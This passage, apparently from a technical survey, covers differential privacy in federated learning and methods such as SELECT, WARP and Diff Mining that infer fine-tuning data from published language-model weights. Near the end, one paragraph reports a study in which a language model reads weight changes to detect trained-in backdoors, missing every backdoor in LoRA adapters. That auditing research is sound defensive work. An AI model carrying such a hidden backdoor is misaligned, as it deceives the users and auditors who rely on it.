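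Neighbouring datasets differ by one example in example-level differential privacy, and by all of one client's data in client-level differential privacy. Example-level protection can suit hospitals, because each record belongs to a different patient, but it doesn't hide facts that many of a hospital's records share, such as which diseases it treats. Client-level protection makes more sense for phones, because all the data on a phone usually belongs to one person.

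*On the Convergence of Differentially Private Federated Learning on Non-Lipschitz Objectives* (2021) describes the standard method for client-level protection. Each client clips its update, which means shrinking it to length C if it is longer. With C = 1, the update (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Adding or removing a client can then change the sum of the updates by at most C, and Gaussian noise added to every entry of the sum hides a change of this size. DP-SGD protects individual examples in the same way, by clipping and adding noise to their gradients instead of client updates.

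The clients can add the noise themselves, which works well with secure aggregation. If 100 clients each add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5C, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 5C, because the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of clients. Without secure aggregation, the server would receive each upload with only a tenth of that noise.

### How the privacy loss adds up

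Every round uses the clients' data again, so the privacy guarantee weakens as training continues. *Utility Fairness for the Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2021) uses the simplest composition rule, under which M rounds that are each (ε, δ)-differentially private are together (Mε, Mδ)-differentially private. This rule greatly overstates the privacy loss over many rounds, because it assumes that the noise helps the attacker as much as possible in every round.

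A more precise method measures the loss of each round by a number called ρ, from a version of the theory known as zero-concentrated differential privacy. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, a round costs ρ = C²/(2s²), and the costs of all rounds add up. A standard formula then converts the total into ε:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

Suppose every client takes part in every round and the noise is five times the clipping bound. Each round then costs ρ = 1/50, and with δ = 0.00001 the results are:

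| Rounds | Total ρ | ε from the formula | ε by simple addition | Highest possible TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 0.4 | 4.7 | 19.6 | 1.4% |
| 200 | 4 | 17.6 | 196 | 40% |

The last column is calculated from the best possible membership attack. In the worst case, the client's update has length C and points in the same direction every round. An attacker who knows everything else can add up the observed changes in that direction. After T rounds, the client has contributed TC and the noise has a standard deviation of 5C√T, so the client's contribution is √T/5 standard deviations. This is 0.89 after 20 rounds and 2.83 after 200.

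A typical client is much harder to detect than this, but the guarantee has to cover the worst case. If the server picks a random subset of clients for each round and keeps the selection secret, the privacy loss per round falls, because the attacker doesn't know which rounds a given client took part in.

### Synthetic data from protected models

Further computation on a differentially private output can't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again. This property is called post-processing. If the server made synthetic images from the 20 protected models in the table, the images would have an ε of about 4.7, whatever algorithm it used and however long it ran. The same guarantee would hold if the server published the images and others trained models on them. If someone also saw the global models from all 200 rounds, only the weaker guarantee of 17.6 would apply.

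This guarantee is a much better argument for privacy than unrecognisable images or a failed membership attack, because it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. DynaFed would qualify, because its synthesis starts from noise and uses only the global models. Starting from real photographs would break the guarantee, as would making several synthetic datasets and choosing the one that scored best on the clients' data.

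The privacy guarantee also depends on who adds the noise. If the server receives exact sums and adds noise before sending out the global model, the noise limits what clients and the public can learn from the model, but not what the server can learn from the sums.

### Hiding the intermediate checkpoints

The standard calculation assumes that the attacker sees every checkpoint. Publishing only the final model might therefore give a better guarantee for the same amount of noise, and this has been proved for some simple models.

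*Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) states that a gradient step never moves two sets of weights further apart if the loss is convex and smooth and the learning rate is small enough, and that it moves them closer together if the loss is also strongly convex. With a loss of ½w² and a learning rate of 0.1, for example, every step shrinks the difference by a tenth. If one person's record shifts the weight by 1, 0.12 of that shift remains after 20 more steps, and each of those steps has added new noise. This effect is called privacy amplification by iteration.

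Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that for convex, smooth losses the privacy loss of the final model eventually stops growing. Training has to keep the weights inside a region of diameter D. If n is the number of examples, η the learning rate and L the largest possible gradient, the loss after T steps is proportional to

min(T, Dn/(Lη))

up to a constant factor. The proof uses the fact that two runs, one with a particular record and one without it, can never be further apart than D. It can therefore ignore everything before the last Dn/(Lη) or so steps and treat the two runs as if they had started those steps at different points. The noise in the remaining steps is enough to hide that difference.

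Reaching this limit can take a very long time. For example, if we treat each of DynaFed's 80 clients as one example and crossing the region takes 100 steps of maximum length, the privacy loss would stop growing after roughly 8,000 rounds, but DynaFed's experiment lasted 200. For strongly convex losses, the limit comes much sooner because the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of n. *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning* (2024) proves that the privacy loss also converges for noisy versions of FedAvg and FedProx.

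Hiding checkpoints matters more when training adds noise only once. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) studies a method that adds noise to the loss function and then runs ordinary gradient descent. Its guarantee covers only the final weights, and releasing the whole sequence could undo this kind of protection. For example, in linear regression, adding a random linear term to the loss changes b but not A, so the differences between checkpoints would still reveal A exactly.

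### Neural networks

Neural network losses aren't convex, and without convexity the final model can reveal as much as the full sequence. Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, proves this by constructing a loss function that makes the model keep evidence from earlier steps. The model has one weight, whose higher digits hold a running score for how likely the target record is to have been in the data. The lower digits hold the newest noisy update. At each step, the gradient adds the evidence from that update to the score and clears the lower digits for the next step.

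In 10,000 training runs, an attacker who saw only the final weight matched the theoretical limit for one who sees every checkpoint. The construction is extremely artificial. Because clipping keeps each gradient small, encoding the score in the weight takes a dataset of ten billion zeros. Annamalai leaves open whether loss functions used in practice can leak this much.

Some guarantees for the final model don't require convexity. If training keeps the weights inside a bounded region, the noise in the last step gives a guarantee on its own, though usually a weak one, because any two models' weights can differ by at most the region's width. *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (Asoodeh and Diaz, 2023) proves a bound that needs neither convexity nor smoothness. According to *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (Chien and Li, 2024),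 that bound is no better than the guarantee from the last step's noise when every step uses all the data.

Chien and Li improve on this for losses whose gradients don't change too abruptly. For some λ between 0 and 1, they require

‖∇ℓ(w) − ∇ℓ(w′)‖ ≤ L‖w − w′‖^λ

where L is now a constant that limits how fast the gradient changes. Annamalai's loss violates this condition because it rounds the weight, which makes the gradient jump. Chien and Li don't claim that neural networks satisfy it in general, and even where it holds, the privacy loss levels off later and at a higher value than for convex losses.

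### Measuring the gap

Audits measure a lower limit on ε, which researchers can compare with the upper limit from the theory.

*Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) audited final models with an attacker that inserts its own gradient into training. The gradient had the maximum permitted length and affected only one weight. When the attacker inserted it at every step, the measured ε matched the theoretical limit for releasing all checkpoints, so hiding the intermediate ones gave no extra protection. The measured ε fell short of the limit when the attacker inserted the gradient only every 5 or 25 steps.

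Cebere and colleagues also let the attacker design the loss, to see whether a stronger attacker could close this gap. Their loss pushes the weight further in whichever direction it already leans, so an early difference survives the later noise. The final model again leaked as much as the theory allows when batches were large compared with the noise. It leaked less with small batches, but the leakage never fell to zero, whereas it can for convex losses.

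A hospital that takes part in every round of a federation is in the same position as the gradient inserted at every step, so hiding the earlier global models would not improve the hospital's worst-case guarantee. This is because the best attack in the table of 20 and 200 rounds needs only the total of all the noisy updates, and if the loss is linear, the final model contains exactly that total.

Random batches make a difference, because an attacker who sees every step can concentrate on those in which the record seems to have been present. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, estimate how much this advantage is worth by calculating ε as if the loss were linear. They compared the estimate with audits of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and of Gemma 2, a Google language model that they fine-tuned on conversations:

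| Model | Batch size | Theoretical ε, all checkpoints | Estimated ε, final model | Measured ε, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 4,096 | 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| Image classifier | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Image classifier | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Smaller batches make the theoretical guarantee much worse but hardly affect the measured leakage. The estimate isn't a guarantee for neural networks, and Steinke and colleagues construct counterexamples where the leakage exceeds it. One of these stores the training history in the weights, much as Annamalai's does.

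*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes the existing audits of final models as nearly tight, meaning within about 30% of the theoretical limit. This differs from the account above but is compatible with it because, as Annamalai notes, the studies the paper cites came closest to that limit without random batches.

Modi and colleagues also show that a low measured ε can mislead. When they added a filter to DP-SGD that removes outliers during training, the measured ε dropped to almost zero, although the theoretical ε stayed the same and accuracy barely fell. They acknowledge that either the filter makes training more private than the theory can show, or current audits can't detect the leakage.

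The gap between the last two columns and the theory is limited reassurance for federated learning. Modi and colleagues point out that a developer can keep attackers from seeing intermediate models by not publishing them, but a federation has to send them to its clients. Audits with access to the training process also come much closer to the theoretical limit. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) reached between 63% and 84% of it with a single training run. A guarantee for the final model also doesn't cover synthetic data made from several checkpoints, because that data depends on all of them.

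### Differentially private synthesis in a federation

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Fed-GLOSS-DP*, have each client make differentially private synthetic images and send those to the server instead of weights. In each round, the client does the following:

1. It computes gradients on its real data, clips them and adds noise.
2. It adjusts a small set of synthetic images until their gradients match the noisy ones.
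3. It trains its local model on the synthetic images for a few steps and repeats the process at the new weights.

The images then approximate how the client's loss changes around the current global model, whereas an ordinary update gives only one direction. The server trains the global model on all the clients' images, but stops before the weights leave the region where the approximation is accurate. Once the client has a noisy gradient, it can adjust the images to match it any number of times without further privacy loss, because this is post-processing.

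Wang and colleagues tested this with five clients, each of which had two CIFAR-10 classes that no other client had. They compared it with DP-FedSGD, in which clients send noisy updates, using the same noise and δ = 0.00001. Synthetic images gave better accuracy for the same ε, especially when ε was small, and required 85% less communication. The paper shows accuracy only as curves, without exact figures. For comparison, Modi and colleagues put the best CIFAR-10 accuracy for private training on pooled data at 60% for ε ≈ 1 and just over 80% for ε ≈ 8, versus more than 99% without privacy.

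The guarantee is only at the example level, so the synthetic images can still show which classes a client has. Early synthetic images in Wang and colleagues' paper contain recognisable outlines of objects such as cars.

Fed-GLOSS-DP adds noise to gradients on the clients' devices, where the real data is available, so it doesn't show whether a server could make useful images from a noisy sequence of global models. The experiments with DynaFed and its successors didn't test this either, because their trajectories contained no privacy noise.

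A rough calculation suggests that it would be hard in a small federation. With about 32 clients per round, as in DynaFed's experiment, noise with a standard deviation of 5C in the sum becomes about 0.16C per weight in the average. In a network with 100,000 weights, the noise vector would have a length of about 49C, while the average update can't be longer than C. Over the five rounds that DynaFed's images have to match, the real changes would add up to at most 5C, while the noise would grow to about 110C.

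With 10,000 clients per round, the noise in one average would have a length of only 0.16C, so a large phone network would have a much better chance than a group of hospitals. Trajectory matching might also filter out some of the noise, because a small synthetic dataset can reproduce weight changes in only a limited number of directions. But the optimisation could just as well produce images that fit the noise.

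## Language models: inferring fine-tuning data from two sets of weights

Many developers publish a language model's weights but not its training data. Often they release both a base model, trained on a huge amount of general text, and a fine-tuned model, made by training the base model further on a smaller dataset. Meta did this with Llama 3, and DeepSeek with its reasoning model R1. An observer then has the first and last checkpoints of the fine-tuning run, but none of the intermediate ones. A FedAvg server likewise has the weights from before and after each client's training, although that training is usually much shorter.

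*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes, while its fine-tuning data may take up less than 1 gigabyte. The weights therefore have plenty of room to store the data. But text is harder to reconstruct than images. Trajectory matching works by gradual adjustment, and an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change "cat" slightly towards "dog". The gradient-inversion attack on BERT got round this by searching for embeddings, but it only had to match the gradients of three sentences.

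### Choosing documents that point towards the final weights

Morris and colleagues' method, SELECT, doesn't write any text. It searches a public collection for documents that would change the base model in the same way as the hidden ones. The observer needs both models, and Morris and colleagues also assume that the observer knows the optimiser and the number of training steps. The method has five steps:

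1. **Build checkpoints.** SELECT mixes the base and final weights in different proportions, which gives a series of artificial checkpoints on the straight line between them.
2. **Label the documents.** If the model is a classifier, the fine-tuned version assigns a label to every public document.
3. **Compute gradients.** At each artificial checkpoint, SELECT computes every document's gradient, but only for the model's last layer.
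4. **Compress them.** It multiplies each gradient by the same random matrix, which shortens it to 4,096 numbers. Random projections like this approximately preserve the inner products between vectors.
5. **Choose.** It adds documents one at a time, so that a training step on the whole selection would point as closely as possible towards the final weights.

Compressing the gradients makes the search practical. The output layer of GPT-2 medium, one of the models in the experiments, has about 51 million weights, so storing its gradients for 10,000 documents would take about 2 terabytes per checkpoint. Compression reduces this to about 160 megabytes.

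The fifth step is necessary because the documents that individually move the weights furthest towards their final values tend to be similar to one another. Suppose a model has two weights that need to move in the direction (1, 1). Training on document A, or on its near-copy B, moves them by (3, 1), and training on document C moves them by (0, 2). A and B each make more progress in that direction than C, but together they move the weights by (6, 2), which changes the first weight three times as much as the second. A and C together move them by (3, 3), which is exactly the right direction.

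The formula in the paper doesn't capture this. It adds up each document's inner product with the target direction, so the highest total always comes from the documents with the highest individual values. The method Morris and colleagues ran presumably compares angles, because its results were very different from simply taking the top documents.

### How good the substitutes are

In the main experiment, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on 10,000 articles from AG News, a dataset of news stories on four topics. They then used SELECT to choose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a new copy of the base model on them. They repeated this with DBPedia, which has 14 categories of factual articles, and with IMDB's positive and negative film reviews.

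| Task | Top individual documents | Random documents | SELECT | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 47.97% | 65.62% | 80.05% | 88.32% |
| DBPedia | 20.48% | 40.15% | 59.91% | 88.01% |
| IMDB | 53.19% | 55.21% | 63.79% | 80.87% |

The fine-tuned model labelled the random documents too, so the 65.62% measures how much an observer can learn from its labels alone. The researchers trained each new model for up to 100 passes and used validation data to pick the best version, which a real observer might not be able to do.

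They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models to predict the text of web pages from MS MARCO, a collection for research on search engines. They measured success by perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The model with 3 billion weights reached 3.31 after fine-tuning on random documents, 2.30 on SELECT's documents and 2.01 on the original data. One passage of the paper reverses the roles of MS MARCO and the Wikipedia passages.

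Choosing the documents with the lowest perplexity, a simpler method that needs no gradients, came close to SELECT, giving 2.76 for this model. The gradients added almost nothing for the smaller model, with 1 billion weights, where the simpler method gave 2.63, compared with 2.61 for SELECT and 4.15 for random documents.

SELECT's results also depend on the optimizer the developer used to fine-tune the hidden model. In a test with the smaller Llama, SELECT's documents gave a perplexity of 1.97 when the developer had used plain gradient descent, 2.15 with Adam and 2.44 with AdamW. Morris and colleagues suggest that AdamW hides part of the signal by shrinking the weights.

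### Substitutes and hidden documents

SELECT does not recover the hidden articles, because it can only return documents that are already in the public collection. In the AG News experiment, these were all Wikipedia passages. Morris and colleagues measured how similar the selected documents were to the hidden ones by computing how far the embeddings of one set would have to move to match those of the other. For AG News, this distance was 1.11 for random documents and 1.07 for SELECT's. In a separate test, replacing all the selected documents with real ones reduced it to 0.685. SELECT closed nearly two-thirds of the gap in accuracy but, if that test also used AG News, only about a tenth of the gap in similarity. Quite different datasets can train nearly the same model, as in linear regression.

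Accuracy still depends heavily on the choice of collection. On the AG News task, Morris and colleagues got 79.2% accuracy by choosing from Wikipedia passages, but only 36.3% from Rotten Tomatoes film reviews. Choosing from AG News articles themselves gave 81.8%, only slightly better than Wikipedia.

Morris and colleagues also tested what happens if the hidden data has leaked into the public collection. As the leaked share of the collection rose from about 10% to 90%, the selected documents became more useful and more similar to the hidden ones. They conclude that an attacker may be able to locate the real data. But random selection would also pick more hidden documents as the leaked share rose: if 90% of a collection is hidden data, about 90% of a random selection will be too. The paper doesn't report how much more often SELECT picks a hidden document than a random draw would, which would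 be a better measure.

### The Mimic Score

Huang, Bilkhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sample Utility for Efficient Data Selection by Mimicking Model Weights*, a paper accepted at ICML 2026, use the same signal to choose training data. Their Mimic Score is for a developer who is training a new model and has the weights of a good existing one, but not its data. If w is the new model's current weights, w_ref the existing model's weights and g an example's gradient, the score is

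−g · (w_ref − w) / ‖w_ref − w‖

This score measures how far training on the example moves the new model towards the existing one. Suppose the vector from the new model to the existing one is (3, 4), which has length 5. An example that moves the weights by (1, 2) scores (3 + 8)/5 = 2.2, while one that moves them by (1, −2) scores (3 − 8)/5 = −1. The developer can give high-scoring examples more influence during training and discard low-scoring ones afterwards.

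The score is good at finding wrong labels. When Huang and colleagues corrupted half the labels in six image datasets, weighting examples by their score raised average accuracy from 69.5% to 74.5%. However, they had trained the reference models on clean data, which a developer with a noisy dataset might not have. In a small language test, they fine-tuned a model on four sets of questions with some wrong answers, and using the score lowered the loss on all four.

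The score mainly reduced the amount of training needed and hardly improved the finished model. On 100 million captioned images from the web, training with the score took 20.7% fewer steps, while the average result on 38 tasks rose from 0.254 to 0.258. Removing 4.7 million low-scoring pairs from a set of 30 million that had already passed another filter raised the average from 0.321 to 0.322.

Huang and colleagues also used the score to guess a model's training set. They filtered a collection of about 10 million captioned images, trained a model on the remaining pairs, and then ranked the whole collection by how strongly each pair pulled towards that model. For the best of the three filters, the top of the ranking overlapped with the real training set by 42.6%, compared with 28.4% for a random selection of the same size.

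This test is more direct than the leaked-data experiment, but it is confounded because the filters kept images with accurate captions, which the Mimic Score also tends to favour. Some of the overlap might therefore appear even if the model had never trained on those images. Repeating the test with a model trained on a random part of the collection would separate the two effects.

### Estimating the mixture of data

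*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the fine-tuning data came from each of several known categories. The observer needs the two models and a few thousand labelled examples from the same source as the hidden data. WARP builds 15 artificial checkpoints between the two models and computes every example's Mimic Score at each one, with the fine-tuned model as the reference. It rescales the scores at each checkpoint to run from 0 to 1 and averages them within each category.

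The simple version then averages over the checkpoints and converts the results directly into proportions. The trained version feeds all the category averages into a small neural network. To train this network, the observer has to fine-tune the base model many times on mixtures with known proportions.

Huang and colleagues tested WARP on BERT and the smallest GPT-2. For each of four text datasets, they used 40 different mixtures of 5,000 examples. They report the mean absolute error of the estimated shares. For example, if the true shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the estimates are 45%, 25%, 22% and 8%, the errors are 5, 5, 2 and 2 percentage points, and their mean is 3.5 points, or 0.035.

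| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| Equal shares for all categories | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| Simple version, real checkpoints | 0.214 | 0.154 |
| Simple version, artificial checkpoints | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| Trained version, real checkpoints | 0.074 | 0.121 |
| Trained version, artificial checkpoints | 0.046 | 0.104 |

WARP was more accurate on average, but membership inference was more accurate in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset, including both tests with Yahoo's ten topics. Membership inference also beat the simple version of WARP on BERT, contrary to the claim in the paper's text that the simple version outperformed all the baselines. For GPT-2, WARP's error of 0.104 is only a third lower than the error from assuming equal shares.

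The categories also make the task easier than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction discusses mixtures of web text, code and scientific writing, but in the experiments each category was a class label, such as a news topic or a star rating. A classifier tends to favour the classes that were most common in its training data, and attackers on federated learning can already estimate class proportions from a client's update. Huang and colleagues say they don't know how WARP would work on large models, which developers usually fine-tune in several stages with different objectives.

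### Real and artificial checkpoints

Surprisingly, artificial checkpoints worked better than real ones saved during fine-tuning. (The figures in the paper's text differ slightly from those in its table, but the order is the same.) Huang and colleagues attribute this to a "smoothness gap". Random batches and a changing learning rate make the real path irregular, so the scores vary for reasons unrelated to the mixture. The artificial path doesn't have this noise, so the pattern is easier to learn.

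This is plausible, especially because the small network was trained on only 32 fine-tuning runs at a time, each providing 150 numbers (ten categories at 15 checkpoints), so it could easily fit noise. But Huang and colleagues didn't test the explanation, for example by averaging neighbouring real checkpoints. When they placed the artificial checkpoints on an arc instead of a straight line, the trained version's errors rose to 0.130 and 0.172, worse than with real checkpoints.

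The geometry of a straight line suggests another explanation. On the line, the direction towards the final weights is the same at every checkpoint, and it is also the direction of travel. Averaging an example's scores along the line, before WARP rescales them, therefore gives approximately

[ℓ(w_base) − ℓ(w_final)] / ‖w_final − w_base‖

which is how much fine-tuning reduced the loss on that example, divided by the distance between the models. Take one weight that moves from 0 to 1 and an example with loss ½(w − 2)². The loss falls from 2 to 0.5, a reduction of 1.5. The scores at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are 1.75, 1.5 and 1.25, and their average is also 1.5.

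On the real path, the direction towards the final weights usually differs from the direction of the next step, so the average has no such simple meaning. Near the end of training, the small remaining distance may mostly reflect the last few batches. This could explain why the simple version did worse than a random guess on BERT with real checkpoints. It would also mean that the simple version barely needs the weights, because an observer could run both models on the labelled examples and compare the losses. The membership-inference baseline starts from this comparison.

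Neither explanation implies that real checkpoints contain less information. Anyone who has the whole trajectory also has its two ends and can build the artificial checkpoints from them, so having the real checkpoints in between can't make the best possible estimate worse. WARP also never uses the change from one checkpoint to the next, which trajectory matching relies on, so it ignores much of what a real trajectory records. WARP's result suggests that the two ends are often enough to infer coarse facts such as class proportions. This fits the hospital experiments, in which a straight line between the first and last models was a strong basis for generating synthetic patients. We can't tell from WARP's result whether a full trajectory would help to recover an individual document.

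### Published pretraining checkpoints

A few developers publish the checkpoints of a whole pretraining run along with the data. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, used 154 checkpoints from each of 18 training runs of Pythia, a family of open models. They scored training examples by how much each one reduces the squared distance to the final weights w*. For a whole batch, this is

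‖w* − wₜ‖² − ‖w* − wₜ₊₁‖²

A negative value means that the batch moved the model away from where it ended up.

Even these trajectories are coarse, with most checkpoints 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, apart. Nishida and colleagues therefore compute each example's gradient at the preceding checkpoint instead of at the step where the model saw it. On the smallest model, the correlation between these approximate scores and scores computed step by step was 0.62 shortly after step 1,000, 0.81 after step 10,000 and 0.95 after step 100,000. The calculation also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas language-model training usually uses adaptive optimisers.

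Literature pulled the model towards its final weights more strongly early in training, and science and computing texts did so more strongly later. In a model with 1.4 billion weights, the share of examples that pushed it away from the final weights rose from at most about 1% in the first half of training to between 8% and 10% near the end. An observer with only the first and last checkpoints could easily miss such changes. These results support the value of real checkpoints more strongly than WARP's comparison counts against it, although Nishida and colleagues already had the training data and weren't trying to infer it.

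*CheckMIABench* (2026) uses published checkpoints to test membership inference fairly. The order of Pythia's training data is known, so for the checkpoint at step 97,000, text from earlier steps is labelled as members and text from the next 1,500 steps as non-members. Both groups come from the same shuffled collection, so an attack can't succeed by recognising a difference in style or subject. The Information Revelation Attack on distilled images probably benefited from such a difference.

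### Describing the data in words

Several recent methods describe the fine-tuning data rather than produce a substitute for it. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) train a model to describe its own weight changes. They use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. They made thousands of adapters, each with a known topic, then trained one further adapter that makes any of the resulting models answer the question "What topic were you trained on?"

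In the main test, each model talked about its topic only when the user's message began with a secret code. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 by comparing them with the truth. Across 100 new topics, Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 with the extra adapter and 1.21 without it. In a second test, each model had learned from 100 invented news stories based on the same headline. The method recovered the headline with an average score of 4.22, although the headline wasn't in the training data.

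The method produces a summary and doesn't reproduce any of the stories. It also failed to find the secret code in any of the 100 cases, although each code had only three digits and was part of the training data. An adapter trained for topics was almost useless for headlines, and vice versa, so an observer would need to know roughly what to look for.

Diff Mining (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) needs no special training. It runs the base and fine-tuned models on ordinary web text and counts which tokens fine-tuning made more likely. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking gives "cake" a higher score even in unrelated passages. To evaluate the method, Kocher and colleagues had a language model judge what share of the top tokens was relevant. They also had an automated investigator guess the subject of the fine-tuning data from those tokens, and another model graded the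 guess from 1 to 5. On both measures, Diff Mining beat an earlier method that compares the models' internal activations, even when two-thirds of the fine-tuning data was ordinary text. One group of tokens consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from headings in the training documents.

These tests concern the subject matter of the fine-tuning data, which seems easier to infer from a model's outputs than from simple statistics of its weights. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) trained 36 adapters on 18 datasets from five fields, including medicine, code and mathematics. Rane then tested whether a classifier could identify the field of an adapter whose dataset it had never seen. The last column gives the uncertainty Rane estimated by resampling whole datasets.

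| What the classifier could use | Accuracy (chance is 20%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the weight changes | 42% | 19–64% |
| Internal activations | 61% | 42–81% |
| Outputs | 64% | 42–86% |

The result for weights might be due to chance. Rane suggests the statistics were too crude, since they recorded the size of the changes but not their directions. Richer representations may do better. *W2T* (2026) reports that a linear classifier can predict attributes of the training data, such as the emotions in a set of texts, from adapter weights alone.

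For each dataset, Rane also trained a third adapter on a new sample. For most datasets the new sample barely overlapped with the old one, but a classifier still identified the adapter's dataset at least 98% of the time with any of the three kinds of evidence. The fingerprint therefore reflects the dataset's general character rather than particular examples.

### Auditing and confidential data

An auditor could use these methods to check a developer's claims about its data, or to discover that an undocumented adapter was trained on medical text. They are much less suitable for proving that a developer used a particular book or article. SELECT would choose a copyrighted article that the developer never used if the article's gradient matched the change in the weights. Such an accusation needs a membership test with a known false-positive rate.

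Auditors may also want to know whether someone trained a backdoor into a model. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read a one-page summary of each weight change. It flagged 40 of 47 updates with a backdoor and none of 80 clean ones. However, a clean result from the weights alone can be misleading. With LoRA adapters, the language model missed all 48 backdoors, because part of the summary described layers that these adapters don't change. When it read a comparison of the models' outputs instead, it found 41 of the 48 and wrongly flagged one of 48 clean adapters.

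For developers, the most immediate risk is commercial. A competitor with SELECT could get some of the benefit of an expensive dataset without seeing any of it, and Morris and colleagues advise developers to be cautious about publishing weights. A more serious risk, for data such as clinical notes, customer conversations and private code, is that someone might recover the text itself. None of the methods above has done this, but language models sometimes repeat training examples word for word when prompted.

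*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures the most that a model could store, not how much an attacker could extract. Full fine-tuning reached 3.95 bits per weight, which would be about 490 megabytes for a model with a billion weights, enough to hold many fine-tuning datasets in full. Some earlier studies found that adapters memorise less than full fine-tuning, but according to the paper, this finding depends on the attack used, and stronger attacks keep appearing.

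A developer could try to block SELECT and WARP by keeping the base model secret, since both need the weights from before fine-tuning. That may not work if the developer publishes several fine-tuned versions. Rane cites work by Horwitz and colleagues, who recovered a model's original weights from several of its LoRA fine-tunes.
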